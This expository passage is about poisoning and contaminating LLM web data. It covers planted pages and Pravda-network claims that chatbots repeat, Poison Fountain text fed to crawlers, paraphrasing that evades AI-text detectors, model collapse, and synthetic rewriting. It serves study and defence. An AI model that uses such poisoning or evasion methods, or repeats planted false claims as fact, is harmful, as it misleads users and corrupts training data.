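Another example comes from Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, which quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among tech reporters at eating hot dogs. The page cited a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating his claim. That is far too soon for companies to have collected the page, trained new models on it and released them, so the chatbots must have found it by searching, and the title is misleading. No other pages contradicted the claim either, since nobody else had written about the subject.

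Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, agrees that people can manipulate AI systems in these ways but doubts that this counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-written text. Making a chatbot repeat a mistake about hot dogs does little for someone who objects to companies training on their writing.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network publishes large amounts of pro-Kremlin material and tries to get it into search results and web crawls. In early 2025 the monitoring organisation NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time, according to *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence* (Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka, 2026). That percentage doesn't show whether the chatbots learned the claims in training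 or found them through search. It also doesn't show that the claims came from Pravda, since other sites may have carried the same story.

A much larger study of what chatbots cite found that Pravda played a small role. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during that year's Latvian parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian ones. Pravda accounted for 1% of the citations to these sources. Most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions.

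Hostile citations did not become more common as the election approached, though they might have if someone had been running a campaign to influence it. The researchers mainly attribute these citations to how the assistants choose sources in each language. The answers were generally factual but rarely mentioned that a source had links to a state.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), offers a more specific explanation. GDI chose data voids, which are topics that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream news did not. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them and examined 128 answers from each.

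| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude answered that Russian state media had reported the capture on 19 July, but that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral gave eight different answers, including one that there was no evidence for the claim and others that stated it as fact. The claim was only weeks old, so both models had almost certainly found it through search.

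These results show what happens when assistants can find only bad sources, but not how often people ask questions that lead to this. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't explain every case. In the Latvian study, the assistants often had other sources available but still used Russian state media when answering in Russian.

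GDI also tried giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 out of 34. Other sites had presumably repeated the same claims. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but blocking the sites clearly did not stop Claude from agreeing with false claims.

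### How developers have responded

The companies have said more about search than about training. In July 2026 the think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims, while 52% directly refuted them. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), Mistral said it took disinformation very seriously and kept improving its detection methods, and OpenAI said ChatGPT cites its sources and filters harmful content. Neither company mentioned training data in the replies InternetUA reported.

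The next month OpenAI announced it had disrupted a social media influence campaign believed to be Russian, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation*. The disruption may make propaganda harder to produce, but it doesn't remove what is already on the web.

The poisoning researcher Mavroudis told Fortune (2025) that companies should check their training data sources more carefully, filter more aggressively and test finished models for bad behaviour. *Anti-AI in the Wild* suggests using activists' own announcements to find the sites that feed crawlers bad text, since all three sites in its main count had appeared in Reddit posts. A corpus builder could block those sites without having to recognise the mistakes in their text. But a website owner who forwards crawlers to Poison Fountain doesn't have to announce it, and can keep showing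 human visitors the normal site.

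## Machine-written text on the crawled web

Language models wrote many of the pages in Common Crawl, though few of its pages are meant to harm language models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of Common Crawl's pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls going back to January 2019, and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

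| Pages in August 2026 | Share with machine-written text |
|---|---|
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
| Only in English | 32.8% |
| With no English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The most central sites, by PageRank, are a few hundred large ones such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville rank towards the bottom. The two least central of the study's six groups account for nearly four-fifths of the increase since the end of 2021.

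The difference between long and short pages matters for training data because corpus filters drop many short pages. But the difference may be partly measurement error. Detectors tend to miss a larger share of machine-written text on short pages, while Visokay and colleagues assumed the share was the same at every length.

### Two kinds of detector

One of the study's two detectors, Open Pangram, is a small language model that the company Pangram trained further on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. Such a detector works well only if its examples resemble the text it will classify, and some collections of examples contain leftovers that reveal which texts a chatbot wrote. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) searched a benchmark of 56,000 texts and found about 20,000 that might contain such leftovers, for example a chatbot's introduction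 to its own answer. A detector trained on those texts could learn to rely on these introductions, which anyone can delete.

The other detector, Binoculars, needs no labelled examples. It relies on machine-written text being easier for a language model to predict than human writing. Predictability also depends on the subject, so Binoculars uses a second language model for comparison:

score = average loss on the actual words ÷ expected loss if a second model had chosen the words

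Suppose the second model's choices on some obscure subject would give a loss of 3.5. An article with a loss of 3.0 scores 0.86, which suggests a machine wrote it, while one with a loss of 3.4 scores 0.97, which is typical of a person. The method fails on text that language models have memorised. For example, a system built on Binoculars in *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) wrongly flagged a website hosting the Bible.

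Both detectors are much weaker outside English. On a non-English benchmark, Binoculars caught only 15.1% of the machine-written text and Open Pangram caught 36.3%. Pangram's commercial detector caught 70.8% of the same texts, so most of them were detectable. Visokay and colleagues ran only Open Pangram on non-English pages, and more than half of those pages were in languages they had no test examples for.

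Binoculars also goes out of date. In April 2025, He, Ardi and colleagues generated 45 sites with an AI tool from Wix, a website builder, and their system missed only about 2% of them. After Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026, the system missed all 67 new sites they generated. The median page score was 0.97, up from 0.86. They also made seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. The system missed every site made with GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3.

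Pangram's commercial detector did much better, correctly classifying all 1,320 pages in a test that included 660 of the new Wix posts. But checking 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, while Binoculars checked them for about $300. A trained detector also has to keep up with new models, much as a spam filter has to keep up with new spam.

Recent evidence on paraphrasing is more limited. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) used a second model to paraphrase machine-written text, which cut the share that one detector caught from 70.3% to 4.6%. He, Ardi and colleagues write that many evasion methods work, but they tested none.

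They did test their system on human writing polished by a language model. It labelled at most 3 of 328 polished sites as machine-written, which was the result they wanted. Open Pangram is designed to flag such text. It flagged 94% of essays and scientific texts that people had written with a language model, compared with 34% for Binoculars. Some of the disagreement between their system and Open Pangram therefore comes from different definitions of machine-written text.

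### From flags to percentages

A raw count of flagged pages includes the detector's mistakes:

share flagged = true share × share caught + (1 − true share) × share wrongly flagged

The table applies Open Pangram's measured error rates to invented true shares.

| Pages | True share | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 72.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| English | 33% | 72.5% | 4.5% | 26.9% |
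| English and another language | 1% | 72.5% | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| No English | 17% | 36.3% | 1% | 7.0% |

The raw count is five times too high in the first row and too low in the second, so it would make the growth between them look smaller than it was. In the third row, nearly all the flags are mistakes, and they cluster on particular sites, which suggests that menus and page templates cause many of them. The 1% in the last row comes from benchmark texts, and the true rate on web pages could be higher. The team had also set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written English text, but it flagged 4.5% on web pages.

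If we know the error rates, we can turn the formula around:

true share = (share flagged − share wrongly flagged) ÷ (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

Visokay and colleagues used a version of this correction with different error rates for different kinds of page. They measured false positives on crawls from before 2022, when almost none of the web came from language models. As a check, they ran 20,100 of those pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which flagged two. They used benchmarks to estimate the share of machine-written pages caught, and allowed both error rates to change once after 2021.

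The published interval for the 24% estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, makes it look more certain than it is. A detector may flag more pages because there is more machine-written text or because it is making more mistakes. In a small trial, the team let the detector's error rate drift over time, and the final estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The data could not show which estimate was right.

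Binoculars, the second detector, was supposed to help with this, but it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls. We would expect this if many of those pages came from new models that Binoculars can't detect, but it also means that the estimate depends mostly on one detector. The differences between groups are more reliable. In every version of the full analysis that fitted the data reasonably well, the least central sites had the most machine-written text, and .gov and .edu sites had the least.

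### Why other studies give different numbers

Other estimates range from 10% to 50%, mainly because they count different things. In the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls and reported the share flagged. He, Ardi and colleagues counted sites made up mostly of machine-written prose. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) counted new websites in the Internet Archive. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* counted newly published articles.

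| Study | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language, corrected for errors | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, uncorrected | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| He, Ardi and colleagues | English sites first seen in early 2026 | Early 2026 | 20.9% |
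| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

The hardest figures to reconcile are Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% for English-only pages, since both come from Common Crawl pages and the Open Pangram detector. Pew included pages with very little text and gave the detector Common Crawl's own text versions, which contain a lot of menus and other boilerplate. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if they counted in a similar way. Pew's 10% is below this range, not within it as they write, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

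Pew Research Center's higher figure comes only from pages with a publication date in their code. According to Pew's account of its methods, only 10% to 15% of pages have one, and those pages may not be typical.

He, Ardi and colleagues judged whole sites because a detector that is often wrong about single pages can be reliable over many. If only 5% of sites were machine-written, a false positive rate of 1% would mean that about one in six flagged sites was a mistake. Their system combined the scores of 15 pages from each site and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites. Their estimate of 20.9% is probably too low, since Binoculars misses text from the newest models.

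Graphite, a marketing firm, averaged the results of three commercial detectors, each of which wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. It found that the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up over the same period. If half of all new pages are machine-written, the share of the whole web will keep rising towards half, but it should rise more slowly as it gets closer. Articles alone therefore don't explain the faster growth. Business sites may explain part of it, since He, Ardi and colleagues found many machine-written sites for plumbers, clinics and other services, and Graphite's count of articles would mostly leave out their pages.

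All of these figures are well below the forecast in a 2022 Europol report, which estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

Most social media is missing from these counts. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, checked 9 million long Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024. They found little machine-written text overall, with monthly peaks of 6.3% in r/askscience and 8.5% in r/teenagers. They set their detector to flag only very clear cases, so they probably missed a lot. The flagged comments got about as many upvotes as human ones. Reddit votes helped choose the training data for GPT-2 and the good examples for DCLM's classifier. This result suggests that votes would not keep machine-written text out of either kind of collection today.

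### Model collapse

The best-known reason to worry about this text is model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

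Rare things disappear first. Suppose that one baking article in 1,000 mentions spelt flour, and a model learns this frequency perfectly. If the model writes 1,000 articles, the chance that none of them mentions spelt is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If that happens, the next model never learns about spelt, and no later model can bring it back. Wheat flour won't be lost, because it appears in hundreds of the articles. Over many generations the text becomes less varied, and one model's errors pass to the next.

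In this experiment, each generation's text replaced the text before it. On the web, new pages mostly join the old ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two situations. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, they proved that if *E* is the first model's error, then

error of model *n* when data is replaced = *E* × *n*

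error of model *n* when data accumulates = *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compares two ways of training successive linear regression models on data generated by earlier ones. If each generation's data replaces the earlier data, the error after ten generations is ten times as large as after the first. If the new data is added to the earlier data, the error is 1.55 times as large and can never exceed 1.65 times. The paper reports the same pattern in small language models trained on children's stories. Shumailov and colleagues had also found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original data in each generation.

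Later work found a different way synthetic data might do harm. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, also studied regression and found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Such a model doesn't deteriorate from one generation to the next, but it benefits less from more data. The result depends on the synthetic data differing systematically from the real data, and nobody knows how well it describes a language model trained on a mixed web crawl.

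Corpus builders have better data available than Shumailov and colleagues used in their main experiment. FineWeb includes snapshots from 2013 onwards, and the old pages in them will not change. People also choose which machine-written text to publish, and often edit it, whereas the experiment passed on whatever the model produced. But the old crawls don't cover events since 2022, so a model may have to learn about those from data with a much larger share of machine-written text.

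### Rewriting the web on purpose

While some researchers warned about synthetic text, others added it to their training data. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) introduced WRAP, which uses a language model to rewrite web pages in styles such as an encyclopedia article or questions and answers. Training on C4 together with these rewrites was about three times as fast as training on C4 alone. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues rewrote web pages on a much larger scale and, as described earlier, got higher average scores from rewritten low-quality pages than from the originals.

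Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared many ways of rewriting web pages. They had language models turn FineWeb pages into several formats and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on the results. In most cases, they mixed the rewritten text half and half with unrewritten FineWeb pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. The table shows the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks.

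| Format of the rewritten pages | Rewritten pages only | Half rewritten, half ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

A model trained only on the highly rated FineWeb pages scored 11.82, and one trained on DCLM's text scored 13.77. Adding ordinary web text helped with every format, mostly by improving results on tests of common sense and everyday language. In a separate test, the benefit held when rewritten text made up 10% to 90% of the mix, and was largest at 60% to 80%.

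Rewriting also made poor pages useful. Training only on pages with the lowest educational ratings gave a score of 8.83. After a language model rewrote those pages as tutorials, training on an equal mix of the rewrites and the highly rated pages gave 12.99, better than training on the highly rated pages alone.

Using a larger model to rewrite text didn't help much. With the maths format, a model with 1 billion parameters produced better training data than one with 27 billion. The variety of the output mattered more. Among the small models, SmolLM2 produced better training data than Qwen 3, even though Qwen 3 followed the instructions for maths problems perfectly in a sample of 1,000 and only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs contained a complete solution. In a larger sample, 76% of Qwen 3's outputs began with the same word, "Problem:", and Niklaus and colleagues think that such uniform text gives a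 model less to learn from.

Some of the gain probably comes from format. Questions, tables and worked solutions look like benchmark questions, and the team warned against treating better benchmark scores as proof of better data in general. Models trained with the new formats did worse than the DCLM model on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the likely continuation of a text. The team rewrote human pages only once, so their results don't show what would happen after many generations.

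We can infer little from these gains about the machine-written pages already on the web, because Niklaus and colleagues knew which page each rewrite came from, chose the instructions and controlled the mix. A crawler gets none of this information. He, Ardi and colleagues found 18 sites that shared one advertising account and contained more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to an invented author. If the owner used the same instructions for thousands of posts, those posts would have the uniformity that made Qwen 3's text less useful.

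### Do quality classifiers favour machine-written pages?

Nobody seems to have compared how a quality classifier scores human and machine-written pages on the same subjects. The closest evidence comes from Poison Fountain's text, which imitates technical documentation and adds mistakes, so it is a poor guide to how classifiers treat an AI-written article about eggs. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild*, FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored this text at 1.21, higher than ordinary FineWeb text. The difference may be small, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's random FineWeb pages averaged 1.19 with the same classifier. DCLM's classifier, as mentioned earlier, would have kept nearly four times as large a share of Poison Fountain's text as of real English pages.

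The training examples for these classifiers give some reason to expect them to favor machine-written text. Some of the good examples for DCLM's classifier were machine-written, so it may have learned to treat words common in chatbot output as signs of quality. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another filtered corpus, uses DCLM's classifier alongside a second one whose good examples also include synthetic text. Nait Saada and colleagues treat text from a good enough language model as an ordinary choice for the good examples.

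FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on scores assigned by a language model, not on machine-written examples. It scored pages higher after a language model had rewritten them, but that model had been told to use Wikipedia's style, so the style alone could explain the increase. A better test would compare pages written by people and by language models in the same style and with the same facts.

Even a modest classifier bias toward machine-written text would have a large effect. If a third of the pages that reach a classifier are machine-written, and it keeps them twice as often as human-written ones, half of the pages it keeps will be machine-written. Length rules may also favor machine-written text, which appears to be more common on long pages. Deduplication won't remove many of these pages if a language model words each one differently.

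Other filtering preferences favour human-written text. FineWeb-Edu favours educational and scientific sites, and machine-written text is rare on .edu domains. A dataset builder could estimate each filter's effect by running a detector for machine-written text on a sample of pages before and after filtering. The detector's mistakes would complicate the comparison, because a filter that removes menus and short pages also changes the detector's error rate.

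### Who wrote it, or whether anyone wants it

Cormack's definition of spam doesn't depend on how the message was written. Airlines and shops have long used software to generate booking confirmations and receipts, which are sent in huge numbers and wanted by nearly everyone who gets them. Google took a similar view of web pages when it replaced its rule on automatically generated text with one about producing pages mainly to manipulate rankings.

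Many of the objections to machine-written sites would still apply if people had written them. He, Ardi and colleagues found a clear financial motive behind 79.6% of the machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 59.9% of the others. One group of 32 nearly identical sites had no adverts, but all of them linked to sites in a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings. Other sites used disused domains that someone had filled with generic articles, including a domain that had belonged to a nonprofit research centre. Link farms and lapsed domains are old spam techniques, and a dataset builder can look for shared advertising accounts or identical site code without deciding who wrote the text.

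The category "machine-written" groups the owner of the egg site with people doing something different, such as a plumber who has a chatbot describe his services or a scientist who uses one to correct her English. It is also a poor guide to accuracy. In findings quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026), Dolezal and colleagues report that more AI-generated text makes the web less varied in meaning and more positive in tone, but they found no statistically significant evidence that it makes the web less accurate.

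A builder who still wanted to remove machine-written pages could remove many of them with Open Pangram. At the error rates in the earlier table, it would reduce the machine-written share of English pages from 33% to about 12% and discard 4.5% of the human-written pages, a small loss for a corpus filter. But it would discard more than a quarter of the human-written pages that mix English with another language. The machine-written pages it missed would probably come disproportionately from the newest models and from people who had tried to hide their use of a model.

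The machine-written category is more useful for deciding what goes into a training mix. Research on model collapse and experiments with rewriting both suggest keeping a good supply of human text, and a detector can estimate the overall share of machine-written text accurately even when it misclassifies many single pages. For older subjects, finding human text by crawl date takes less work than using any detector, because almost everything Common Crawl collected before 2022 is human writing. A builder could take a fixed share of the corpus from those years and use detectors only to estimate how much human text the newer crawls add.
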